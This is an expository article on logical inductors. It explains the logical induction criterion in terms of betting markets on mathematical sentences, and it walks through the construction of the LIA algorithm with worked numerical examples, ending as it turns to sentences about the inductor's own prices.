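# Logical inductors: what is proved, what is open, and what it would take to machine-check the theory

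## What does the logical induction criterion say?

A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities day by day as proofs come in. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea, set a single condition on the probabilities called the logical induction criterion, and proved that a computer program can meet it. The criterion treats each sentence as a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and treats the sentence's probability as the share's price. Aaronson (2016), in *Stuff That's Happened*, described this set-up as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures". Under the criterion, no betting strategy that a computer can work out quickly may earn unlimited profit at those prices while risking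 only a limited sum.

These prices express logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still not know the output. The input may have been set by a coin toss that nobody watched, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even, and the person has not done the calculation. Resolving the doubt about the toss requires looking at the coin, but the doubt about the digit is logical uncertainty, which enough arithmetic can resolve without any new observation.

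People are often uncertain about mathematical statements, and they can sometimes express that uncertainty as a probability. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of a very remote digit of pi. Most people would assign a one-in-ten chance to each possible value, even though nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly distributed. For a huge number N that nobody has tested for small divisors, a sensible estimate of the probability that N is prime is about 1/ln N.

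### Why ordinary probability cannot express the doubt

Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let A be "1+1=2" and let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, it is a fact of arithmetic, so A implies B, and a perfect reasoner has to be at least as sure of B as of A. The same argument applies to any theorem, so every theorem gets probability 1 and every refutable sentence gets probability 0, even before anyone has found a proof or refutation. Philosophers call a reasoner with such beliefs logically omniscient.

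An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it gives probability 1 to whatever is trivially true, gives equivalent sentences equal probabilities, and makes the probability of A equal to that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". Yuan credits Haim Gaifman with the theorem that an assignment giving probability 1 to a theory's axioms is coherent exactly when it comes from a probability measure on the theory's models, the structures in which its axioms hold. The probability of a sentence is then the chance that it is true in a randomly chosen model.

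Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, covering addition, multiplication and the principle of induction. Its sentences can also make claims about proofs, because a number can encode an entire proof (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes some of its sentences, which are true in some of its models and false in others. Coherent probabilities can express doubt only about these sentences, so they cannot express doubt about a given digit of pi, which is the same in every model.

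I. J. Good pointed out the difficulty in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers. *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (Hacking, 1967) considers a person who must bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed relaxing the rule about implication until the reasoner has proved the implication. This avoids that absurd requirement, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open which probability to assign when one suspects a connection and cannot yet prove it.

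Logicians developed the theory of probabilities on sentences. Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) supplied the notion of coherence. Gaifman and Snir (1982) studied probability functions over the sentences of richer formal languages, with models as the "worlds", and Gaifman's *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements* (2004) considered reasoners with limited deductive capacity. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) defined a prior over whole theories that a program can approximate. Roughly, one draws sentences at random, short ones more often, throws out any that contradict earlier draws, and takes the probability of a sentence to be its chance of coming out true. Both Demski's probabilities and a logical inductor's are coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues see the advance as one of timing, because a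 logical inductor's probabilities become reasonable well before the sentences are proved or disproved.

Logical inductors give up Gaifman's requirement that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general law should become certain of the law in the limit. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable procedure can approximate beliefs that meet this requirement, satisfy even a weak form of coherence, and avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 on unproved matters. Logical inductors keep coherence and avoid those extreme probabilities.

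### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

In this theory, a market is a computable sequence of price lists, one per day. The list for day n gives each sentence φ a rational price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, and a price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75%. One day's list might price "1+1=2" at 0.90, "1+1≠2" at 0.05 and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 0.98. The definition of a market allows these prices, though they would be strange beliefs.

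Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, and a reasoner who fills in one column a day. They want the entries written out to separate what the reasoner already knows from what it could work out. For example, most people know that "1+1 is even" is true, but they have to count the ones to tell whether a much longer sum of ones is even.

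A sequence is computable if a Turing machine can produce it. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. Every ordinary program has a Turing machine that computes the same thing.

A deductive process is a computable, growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ represents what mathematicians have proved by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The definition allows any such sequence, so all the mathematical content comes from the theory whose theorems one chooses to include.

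A more realistic picture, also from Garrabrant and colleagues, is a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a curated database. Such proofs are checked with a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. A user writes definitions and proofs in a formal language, and a small program verifies every step. A reader has to trust that program and the definitions, but doesn't have to trust that the author was careful. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have used Lean 4 on a related subject, programs that cooperate with each other based on proofs about each other's code.

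A plausible world on day n assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects the Boolean connectives (and, or, not, if-then) and makes everything in Dₙ true. For example, if Dₙ contains only the sentence "φ or ψ", where φ and ψ are unrelated as far as Boolean logic goes, then a plausible world may make both true, only φ true, or only ψ true, but not both false.

A plausible world only has to pass the Boolean test, which depends only on how connectives join sentences. The test treats "1+1=2", or a whole statement that begins "there exists an x", as a single unit. Until the deductive process has issued "1+1=2", or something that implies it by Boolean logic, there are plausible worlds in which 1+1=2 is false. The definition deliberately allows this because a limited reasoner can check a finite list of sentences for Boolean consistency, but has no general way to tell whether a truth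 assignment agrees with all of arithmetic.

### Trades that depend on prices

The criterion tests a market by letting strategies bet against it, and a sensible bet depends on the price. Expressible features are the permitted forms of dependence. An expressible feature is a continuous function of past and present prices, built from prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, maximum and a safe reciprocal, 1/max(1, x), which never divides by anything smaller than 1. For example, the feature

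max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ))

compares the price of φ on day 6 with the price of ψ on day 7. If φ cost 50 cents and ψ cost 20 cents, its value is 0.3. If ψ cost more than φ, its value is 0.

The permitted operations can express minimum, absolute value, and division by any quantity that stays above a fixed positive number, but not a switch that jumps from 0 to 1 when a price crosses 50 cents, because a jump is not continuous. Garrabrant and colleagues call the exact list of operations somewhat arbitrary. They need a class of continuous functions that a program can write down quickly and that is rich enough to pick out mispriced shares.

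A trading strategy for day n names finitely many sentences φ₁, …, φₖ and attaches to each an expressible feature ξᵢ, which gives the number of shares to buy. A negative number means a sale. The strategy also has a cash term, which records the money that changes hands:

c = −(ξ₁·Pₙ(φ₁) + … + ξₖ·Pₙ(φₖ)).

Suppose that on day 7 the strategy is to buy three shares of φ at 40 cents and sell two shares of ψ at 30 cents. The purchase costs $1.20 and the sale brings in 60 cents, so the trade is −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. With the cash term included, every trade is worth zero at that day's prices. A strategy can gain only if the shares later turn out to be worth more or less than their price that day.

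The amounts in that example were fixed, but they can also depend on prices. Every plausible world gives φ and "not not φ" the same truth value, so their prices ought to agree. One strategy buys a number of shares of φ equal to the price of "not not φ" minus the price of φ, in dollars, and sells the same number of shares of "not not φ". If φ is priced at 40 cents and "not not φ" at 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, leaving a profit of one cent. If φ has the higher price, the difference is negative, and the same formula sells φ and buys "not not φ".

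A trader is an infinite sequence of trading strategies, one for each day, with each strategy written as a formula. For example, "Buy one share of '1+1=2' every day" is a trader, and so is the strategy about double negation, repeated daily.

### What it takes to exploit a market

A trader's net worth on day n, in a world plausible on that day, is the total value in that world of everything it has bought and sold so far, including cash. The trader exploits the market if its net worths, taken over all days and the worlds plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above. In symbols, these net worths are the values W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) for every day n and every world W plausible on day n, where Tᵢ is the trade on day i.

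In a simple example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. After n days the trader holds n shares and has paid n/2 dollars. Let t be the day the deductive process issues "1+1=2". Before day t there may still be plausible worlds in which the sentence is false, and in those worlds the trader is down n/2 dollars. From day t onwards each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader is up n − n/2 = n/2 dollars.

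If t is 100, the trader's largest loss is $49.50, on day 99. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, and the gain keeps growing by 50 cents a day. The loss never exceeds t/2 dollars and the profit grows without bound, so the trader exploits the market without needing to know t in advance.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Let φ and ψ be two sentences that Peano arithmetic cannot decide, although it does prove "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all, and so holds −5 + 10φ + 10ψ. This is what the portfolio is worth under each combination of truth values:

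| φ | ψ | Net worth | Plausible once the process has issued "φ or ψ"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | −$5 | no |
| true | false | +$5 | yes |
| false | true | +$5 | yes |
| true | true | +$15 | yes |

The proof of the disjunction rules out the only row in which the trader loses money. From then on the trader is at least $5 ahead in every plausible world, even though neither sentence is ever decided. A single purchase like this is not exploitation, because the gain of $5 or $15 is bounded. But if the market keeps offering the two sentences at 20 and 30 cents, the trader can buy another batch each day and profit without limit. To avoid exploitation, a market's prices must therefore respect logical relations between undecidable sentences, even though shares in them never pay out in the ordinary sense.

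The limit on a trader's losses has to hold in every plausible world, but the unlimited profit need only appear in some of them. Suppose a market halves the price of an undecidable sentence every day, from 50 cents to 25 to 12.5 and so on. A trader who buys one share a day spends less than a dollar in total. In worlds where the sentence is true, those shares are worth n dollars after n days. These worlds stay plausible forever because the sentence is never refuted, so the trader exploits the market even though the sentence is never proved.

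A shorter paper by the same group, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), states the general result that a logical inductor's price for a sentence tends to 0 only if the theory refutes the sentence, and to 1 only if the theory proves it.

### The criterion

The criterion considers only traders that are efficiently computable. A sequence is efficiently computable if some program produces its nth item in time polynomial in n, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible" because it grows much more slowly than exponential time, such as 2ⁿ. An efficiently computable trader can use more computing time each day, but the limit grows only at a polynomial rate.

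The time limit applies to writing down the strategy. The trader's program outputs a formula with variables for the prices, and the market's prices replace those variables afterwards. A trader can therefore respond to prices that its program does not have time to compute.

A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, by an explicit construction, that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

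*Logical Induction* limits traders to polynomial time because polynomial-time programs combine conveniently in proofs, but it does not insist on that limit. A stricter one, say n² steps, would give an inductor that runs faster but detects fewer patterns.

A ban on exploitation leads to good probabilities because traders can profit from patterns that the prices miss. If a polynomial-time program can detect a regularity in mathematics that the prices keep missing, a trader can bet on it repeatedly and, if it manages its risk, exploit the market. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore come to reflect every such regularity. For example, take the claims "the nth digit of pi is a 7" for larger and larger n, and suppose that about a tenth of them are true and that no fast method predicts which. A market that kept pricing them at 30 cents would keep losing money to a trader who sold them.

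The main evidence that the logical induction criterion is a good one is how much follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed the theory to satisfy two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation by feasible strategies. Ten more followed as theorems, including calibration (roughly, about 80% of the sentences priced near 80% turn out to be true), coherence in the limit and a form of trust in one's own future beliefs. The theory does not satisfy Gaifman's requirement about general laws, and it provides neither efficiency nor a way to direct thought towards the questions that matter for a decision. They call the situation interesting but unclear for the last two properties, which are sensible answers to questions about impossible suppositions and the use of old evidence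 for new theories. They also concede that there is room to disagree about the ten successes, since some hold only in the limit or with errors that may shrink very slowly.

### Why traders must be continuous

Without the requirement that features be continuous, no computable market could satisfy the criterion. Consider a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Arithmetic can express χ because the market is computable and arithmetic can describe computations. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true, and a share bought at that price pays a dollar. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false, and anyone who sells a share keeps the money. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above would therefore profit at every possible price.

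Such a trader would exploit every computable market over a theory like Peano arithmetic. Suppose there is a new sentence of this type each day, about that day's price, and the trader waits until the deductive process has settled one bet before placing the next. Each bet risks at most 50 cents and gains at least 50 cents, so the trader's profits would grow without bound while its losses stayed bounded. No market would then meet the criterion, so logical inductors would not exist.

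A continuous trader has to pass gradually from buying to selling. It might, for instance, hold this many shares of χ:

max(−1, min(1, 100·(0.5 − Pₙ(χ)))).

Under this formula, the trader buys a full share at 49 cents or less, sells a full share at 51 cents or more, and shifts continuously from buying to selling in between, making no trade at exactly 50 cents. Any continuous strategy for trading a single sentence that buys at one price and sells at another makes no trade at some price in between, and a market can choose that price. For strategies that trade in many sentences at once, the existence proof uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, as Oscar Cunningham notes in a comment under Yuan's post. For sentences like χ, a logical inductor's prices settle close to 50 cents.

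Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity to mean that the trader sees prices only to finite precision, so a small enough change in a price makes almost no difference to its trades. This restriction limits traders little in practice. Many of their arguments start with a trader that switches actions when a price crosses a threshold, and the full proofs replace it with a continuous trader that behaves almost identically.

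The time limit on traders blocks a second way to do the same trick. A trader with enough time to run the market's program could compute the price of χ in advance and then order a fixed amount, either buying or selling one share. Continuity alone would not stop this, because a fixed amount is a continuous function of the prices.

### What changes from the Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent regards as fair but that together guarantee it a loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue for the laws of probability: an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws will accept such a set of bets, so a rational agent obeys them. The laws given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* require probability 1 for every tautology and, in some versions, for every logical truth. Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that this is a demanding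 standard for anyone who does mathematics, because a bookie who knows one logical fact that the agent doesn't can construct a Dutch book. The logical induction criterion keeps the idea that bad beliefs lose money, but weakens nearly every other part of the argument. The bookie must be an efficiently computable trader, and it must make unlimited profit at limited risk, not just a sure gain. The worlds that are plausible on a given day determine what counts as a loss that day. A logical inductor may therefore misprice any finite number of theorems and lose a million dollars to one trader, as long as its losses to that trader eventually stop.

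Some defenders of subjective probability deny that logical omniscience was ever a problem. Matt Leifer argued in a comment on Aaronson's post that the Dutch book rule forbids only bets that the agent *believes* are sure losses. On this reading, a mathematician who does not know whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable can bet on it either way without being irrational, so rationality does not require logical omniscience. In his view, the work on logical induction identifies conditions under which an agent should reason inductively about mathematics, but solves no deeper problem.

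Leifer's rule gives very little guidance about which probabilities to hold, though he may well be right that ignorance of a theorem is no failure of rationality. Someone could assign 90% to "the nth digit of pi is a 7" for digit after digit without breaking the rule, as long as they never believed that a particular set of bets was sure to lose. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, these probabilities fail the logical induction criterion, because a simple trader can profit by selling shares in those sentences forever.

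## How is a computable logical inductor built?

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. There are infinitely many such traders, and their orders may depend on the prices the market is about to set. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this problem with a program called LIA ("logical induction algorithm"), which has three parts. MarketMaker takes a single trader and finds prices at which that trader gains almost nothing. Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose. TradingFirm uses Budgeter to merge all the efficient traders into one large trader, which it hands to MarketMaker. The prices MarketMaker finds each day are LIA's probabilities for that day.

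### Prices at which one trader cannot profit

For one sentence φ and one trader, the trader's strategy on a given day is a formula that gives the number of shares of φ it buys at each possible price p, with a negative number for a sale. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) gives a simple way to choose p. In its game, a gambler announces a continuous rule for how much to bet at each probability, and a forecaster then picks the probability. If the rule gives zero at some probability, the forecaster picks that one, and no money changes hands. Otherwise, by continuity, the gambler either buys at every probability or sells at every probability. If the gambler always buys, the forecaster picks 1, because a share then costs a dollar and can never pay more than that. If the gambler always sells, the forecaster picks 0, because the gambler then receives nothing for the shares.

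For a single sentence, a program can find such a price by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. Suppose the trader demands 0.6 − p shares at price p. It would buy at 0.5 and sell at 0.75, so the right price is between them. Further halving converges to 0.6, where the trader does nothing. Vovk and colleagues used ten such steps per forecast in a small experiment on 1,000 random bits, and their forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard method that tracks the frequency of ones.

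Halving fails when a trader deals in many sentences, because the demand for one sentence can depend on the price of another. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a price-adjustment map. Let V be a candidate price list, and let T(V)[φ] be the number of shares of φ that the trader buys at those prices. The map, which they call fix, sends V to a new price list:

fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])).

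The map sets the new price of φ to the old price plus the number of shares the trader demands, cut off at 0 and 1. Prices rise where the trader would buy and fall where it would sell. Only the map's fixed points matter, meaning the prices it leaves unchanged, so it does no harm to add a price to a number of shares, although this is odd, as noted in the paper.

A fixed point is a price list that the map leaves unchanged. Suppose the trader buys some φ at a fixed point. The map then adds a positive number to the price of φ, and the price stays where it is. This can only happen if the price is already 1. By the same reasoning, the trader only sells sentences whose price is 0. In any world W, the whole trade is worth

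the sum over all φ of T(V)[φ] · (W(φ) − V(φ)),

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. If the trader buys φ, the price V(φ) is 1, so the bracket is zero or negative. If the trader sells φ, the price is 0, so the bracket is zero or positive, and it multiplies a negative number of shares. No term is ever positive, so the trader gains nothing in any world.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that every continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The theorem applies here because the possible price lists for k sentences form a k-dimensional cube with sides from 0 to 1, the cut-off in the formula keeps the map inside the cube, and the map is continuous because the trader is. This is the only step of the construction that uses the theorem, and it is why traders must be continuous. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* proves a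 similar result for forecasts with many dimensions. Either the gambler's bet is zero at some forecast, or it points straight out of the permitted region at some forecast on the region's edge.

Applying the map repeatedly does not always lead to the fixed point. In *Logical inductor construction*, a set of reading notes on a wiki, IssaRice motivates the formula by saying that the map makes large adjustments when the trader trades a lot and small ones when it is nearly satisfied. For the trader who demands 0.6 − p, one application is enough, since p + (0.6 − p) = 0.6. If a trader demands three times as much, 3·(0.6 − p), the fixed point is still 0.6, but starting from 0.5 the map gives 0.8, 0.2, 1 and 0, and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

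### How a program finds the prices

A market's prices must be rational numbers, but a fixed point need not be rational. For example, a trader who demands 0.5 − p² shares at price p demands zero shares only when p is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. On day n, MarketMaker therefore accepts any rational price list at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world.

The program finds suitable prices by brute force. It goes through all finite lists of sentences with rational prices in a fixed order, testing each until one passes. Each test is a finite calculation because the trader's strategy involves only finitely many sentences. If it involves k sentences, there are 2ᵏ combinations of truth values, and the program computes the trader's gain under each by exact arithmetic.

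The search always ends. The trader's largest gain over those combinations is a continuous function of the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point, so it stays below 2⁻ⁿ throughout some small region around that point. Every such region contains rational price lists, so the search eventually reaches an acceptable one. Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding a fixed point, but the search only requires that one exists.

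The trader who demands 0.5 − p² shares at price p shows how the tolerance tightens. On day 3 the permitted gain is 12.5 cents, and a price of 50 cents passes because the trader buys a quarter of a share and gains exactly that much if φ is true. By day 10 the permitted gain is about a tenth of a cent. A price of 70 cents then fails, because the trader could make 0.3 cents, while 70.7 cents passes.

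If MarketMaker receives a single trader's strategy each day and sets the prices against it, that trader's total gain in any world is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds one dollar. A trader with bounded gains does not exploit the market, so no single trader can exploit prices set this way.

MarketMaker checks every assignment of true and false to the sentences in the trade, including assignments that make "1+1=2" false. It doesn't use the deductive process, and proved sentences affect LIA's prices only through the traders' budgets.

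### Why traders need budgets

MarketMaker handles one trader at a time, so using it against all efficient traders means combining them into a single trader. Simply adding them together doesn't work, because for every trader who exploits the market, another places the opposite orders at a thousand times the size. The sum of these two loses money whenever the exploiting trader wins, so a market could be safe against the sum of all the traders and still be open to exploitation by one of them.

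Budgeter prevents this by capping losses. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a positive whole number, and produces a copy of the trader that never falls below −b dollars in any world plausible at the time. On day n, let M be the money the trader has left in a plausible world W, which is b plus the value in W of everything it has traded so far. Let L be the amount that the day's trade would lose in W. Budgeter multiplies the trade by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

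1 / max(1, L/M).

If the trader can afford the loss in every plausible world, this factor is 1 and the trade is unchanged. IssaRice gives an example where the trader cannot afford it. Someone has $10 and is about to lose either $30 or $50, without knowing which. Scaling the trade by 10/50 reduces these losses to $6 and $10, so the $10 covers either one. Scaling by 10/30 would not be safe, because the larger loss would still be more than $16.

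The day's loss L depends on prices that MarketMaker has yet to choose, so the scaling factor has to be a formula too. The formula uses the safe reciprocal, 1/max(1, x). M is an ordinary positive number, since the earlier prices are known, and the program can write the smallest of several quantities using maximum and multiplication by −1. The scaled trade is therefore still continuous and expressible, so MarketMaker can handle it. There are infinitely many plausible worlds, but only the truth values of the sentences the trader has traded matter, so Budgeter has finitely many cases to check.

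Budgeter also has a clause that permanently stops the scaled-down copy from trading. It applies once the original trader's holdings were worth −b dollars or less on some earlier day, in a world that was plausible on that day. IssaRice wondered whether this ever happens. It does, because the clause tests the original trader's holdings, not the copy's. The copy trades exactly like the original until the first day the original would overspend. It makes one reduced trade that day and never trades again.

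A small budget can therefore stop a good trader before it profits. In the earlier example, a trader buys a share of "1+1=2" every day at 50 cents, and a proof arrives on day 100. The trader is down $49.50 just before the proof, so every copy with a budget of $49 or less has already stopped trading. The copy with a $50 budget is never stopped and goes on to make unlimited profit. In general, a trader who exploits a market has some limit to its losses, so a copy with a budget above that limit makes the same trades and exploits the market too. Since nobody knows the right budget in advance, TradingFirm runs every trader with every budget.

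### Listing every efficient trader

TradingFirm requires a computable list that contains every efficiently computable trader. No algorithm can tell in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the list can't be made by inspecting programs and keeping the fast ones. Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard workaround of listing all pairs of a Turing machine M and a polynomial f with whole-number coefficients, such as n² or 3n³ + 5. On day n, the trader for each pair runs M on the input n for at most f(n) steps. If M halts in time and outputs a valid trading strategy for day n, the trader uses that strategy. Otherwise it makes no trade that day.

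This list contains only efficiently computable traders, because f limits each trader's running time. It contains all of them, because some machine produces each one's strategies within some polynomial bound, and the list includes that pair of machine and bound. Most traders appear many times, which does no harm. For example, a machine that needs 3n² steps appears under 3n² and every larger polynomial. It also appears under n², where it always runs out of time and never trades.

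The time limit has to grow with the day number. A fixed limit of, say, a million steps would leave out traders whose computations take longer each day. Without any limit, the program would get stuck on the first machine that never halts.

Only this list depends on polynomial time. MarketMaker and Budgeter work for any trader, so if a program can list a class of traders in this way, the same construction yields a market that no trader in the class can exploit. No program can list all computable traders this way. If one could, the construction would give a computable market that no computable trader exploits. But a computable trader with no time limit can work out any computable market's prices in advance and exploit it, so a computable inductor can be safe only against a smaller class.

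### One firm that trades for everyone

On day n, TradingFirm adds up the trades of all budgeted copies, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars. Trader 1's copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on have weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which sum to 1/2. The weights of trader 2's copies sum to 1/4, and those of trader 3's copies sum to 1/8.

This sum runs over infinitely many traders and budgets, so a program cannot write it down as it stands. TradingFirm includes trader k only from day k onwards, so there are only n traders on day n. It then computes a number C so large that none of these traders could have lost C dollars by the end of day n, whatever that day's prices are. It can calculate C from the formulas because prices lie between 0 and 1, and bounds on the parts of an expression give a bound on the whole. For instance, a product is at most the product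 of the bounds on its factors. Budgets above C never restrict these traders, so all the copies of a trader with those budgets make the same trade as the original. TradingFirm replaces them with a single copy of the trade, with weight 2^(−k−C), which makes the sum a finite formula.

TradingFirm exploits any market that some efficient trader exploits. Suppose trader k does. Missing the first k − 1 days changes its holdings by a fixed amount, so it still exploits the market when it starts on day k. Some copy of it, with some budget b, then exploits the market too, and TradingFirm receives 2^(−k−b) of that copy's profit. A copy with budget b′ can never be more than b′ dollars down in a plausible world. The losses of all the copies together are therefore at most the sum of b′·2^(−k′−b′) over every trader k′ and budget b′, which comes to exactly $2. The firm's net worth in any plausible world is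 at least

2^(−k−b) × (the copy's net worth) − 2.

A positive fraction of an unbounded profit is still unbounded after subtracting $2. Since the firm as a whole can never be more than $2 down, it exploits the market.

The fraction can be tiny. Suppose the trader who buys "1+1=2" at 50 cents is first on the list, and its copy has a $50 budget. The copy's weight is 2⁻⁵¹ and the trader makes 50 cents a day, so this bound on the firm's net worth becomes positive only after 2⁵³ days, or about nine quadrillion. The proof still works because the definition of exploitation sets no time limit.

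### The program and the proof

With these parts in hand, LIA takes one line. On day n it calculates

LIAₙ = MarketMakerₙ(TradingFirmₙ(LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁), LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁).

On day n, TradingFirm takes the prices from previous days and returns a formula for the day's trades, with the new prices as variables. MarketMaker then searches for prices at which those trades gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Those prices are LIA's probabilities for day n, and they go into the next day's calculation. MarketMaker prices only the sentences that appear in the formula, and LIA gives every other sentence probability 0 that day, so each day's beliefs fit in a finite list.

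A short proof by contradiction shows that LIA is a logical inductor. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploits LIA. Then TradingFirm also exploits LIA, because it exploits any market that an efficiently computable trader exploits. But MarketMaker sets LIA's prices so that TradingFirm's total gain never exceeds one dollar in any world, so TradingFirm cannot exploit LIA.

TradingFirm does not have to be efficient, because MarketMaker works against any trader whose formula it has. The proof doesn't require LIA to be fast either. LIA's running time isn't well defined until one fixes the order of the traders and the order in which MarketMaker tries prices.

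### A market with two traders

A small market with one sentence, φ, shows how the parts work together. The deductive process never settles φ, and no other sentence bears on it. Trader 1 demands 0.6 − p shares of φ at price p, so it acts as if φ were 60% likely. Trader 2 enters on day 2 and demands 0.9 − p shares. In this example, later traders on the list do nothing and MarketMaker finds exact fixed points.

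On day 1 the firm contains only trader 1, with total weight 1/2, so its demand is ½(0.6 − p). This is zero at a price of 0.60. On day 2, trader 2 joins with total weight 1/4, and the firm's demand is

½(0.6 − p) + ¼(0.9 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p,

which is zero at 0.70. At that price trader 1 wants to sell 0.1 shares and trader 2 wants to buy 0.2. After weighting, 0.05 shares sold meet 0.05 shares bought, and the firm as a whole holds nothing. If φ is true, trader 2's side of the deal gains 1.5 cents and trader 1's side loses the same. If φ is false, 3.5 cents go the other way. The price is the average of the two traders' opinions, with trader 1's counting twice as much.

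The budgets do not affect trading yet, but they will by day 9. At a price of 0.70, trader 2 buys 0.2 shares a day before weighting, so it loses 14 cents a day in worlds where φ is false. From day 2 to day 8 it loses 98 cents in those worlds. On day 9 its copy with a $1 budget has 2 cents left and can make only a small trade. On day 10 that copy closes, and trader 2 loses half its weight.

| Day | Price of φ | Trader 1, after weighting | Trader 2, after weighting |
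|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | no trade | not yet in the market |
| 2 to 8 | 0.70 | sells 0.05 | buys 0.05 |
| 9 | about 0.67 | sells about 0.033 | buys about 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.66 | sells 0.03 | buys 0.03 |

Trader 2's larger budgets run out in turn, and the price drifts back towards 0.60. Trader 1 also loses money in the worlds where φ is true, but its losses shrink as the price approaches its estimate, and even its $1 copy never closes. A trader with a limited budget can't bet forever against the market on a sentence that nobody will ever settle.

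Suppose instead that φ is proved and the deductive process issues it on day 5. Worlds in which φ is false are no longer plausible, so trader 2 can no longer lose money by buying. Trader 1 now loses 3 cents a day in every plausible world. Its $1 copy makes its last trade on day 35, and on day 36 the price is 0.75. As more of trader 1's copies stop trading, the price climbs towards 0.90. It continues to 1 only if the firm includes a trader that keeps buying at any price below $1. The full construction includes such a trader.

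LIA thus learns from proofs by bankrupting traders who bet against what has been proved. No step in the program works out what else a new theorem makes likely. Garrabrant and colleagues concede in their shorter paper that how the inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent, and they leave room for a more principled account.

### A trader for whom no price clears

Suppose instead that a trader buys one share of φ if the price is below 0.5 and sells one share otherwise. The price-adjustment map adds 1 to any price below 0.5, which the cut-off reduces to 1, and subtracts 1 from any other price, which the cut-off raises to 0. No price stays the same. Brouwer's theorem does not apply because the map jumps at 0.5.

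An approximate answer doesn't help either. At any price below 50 cents, the trader gains more than 50 cents if φ is true. At 50 cents or above, it gains at least 50 cents if φ is false. So at every price, the trader makes at least 50 cents in some world. MarketMaker can allow a gain of 50 cents on day 1, when its tolerance is exactly that amount. On day 2 the tolerance is 25 cents, so the search would run forever.

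This holds for any sentence φ, because MarketMaker has to limit its losses whether φ is true or false. If the sentence is χ, which is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, the trader would actually make money at every price.

Vovk and colleagues discuss the same obstacle in forecasting, using Dawid's example of a sequence in which each event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below one half. No forecasting method can be well calibrated on such a sequence, because events with low forecasts always happen and events with high forecasts never do. A forecaster that has to satisfy only continuous tests settles close to one half, as a logical inductor does with χ. To satisfy tests with sharp thresholds, the forecaster apparently has to randomize, though a small amount of randomness is enough. LIA sets deterministic prices, which it can do only because the criterion excludes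 traders with sharp thresholds.

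## What does a logical inductor believe about its own beliefs?

A logical inductor is a program, and a theory such as Peano arithmetic can describe programs. The sentences it prices therefore include claims about its own prices, such as "on day 1,000, the price of Goldbach's conjecture will be above 0.7". This can lead to paradox, because a sentence can refer to its own price.

### Sentences about prices

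A theory represents a computable function f if it has a formula such that, whenever f(n) = y, the theory proves that y is the only number the formula pairs with n. Peano arithmetic represents every computable function. A market is a computable function, so arithmetic has an expression for "the price of φ on day n", which can appear in a sentence like any other name for a number.

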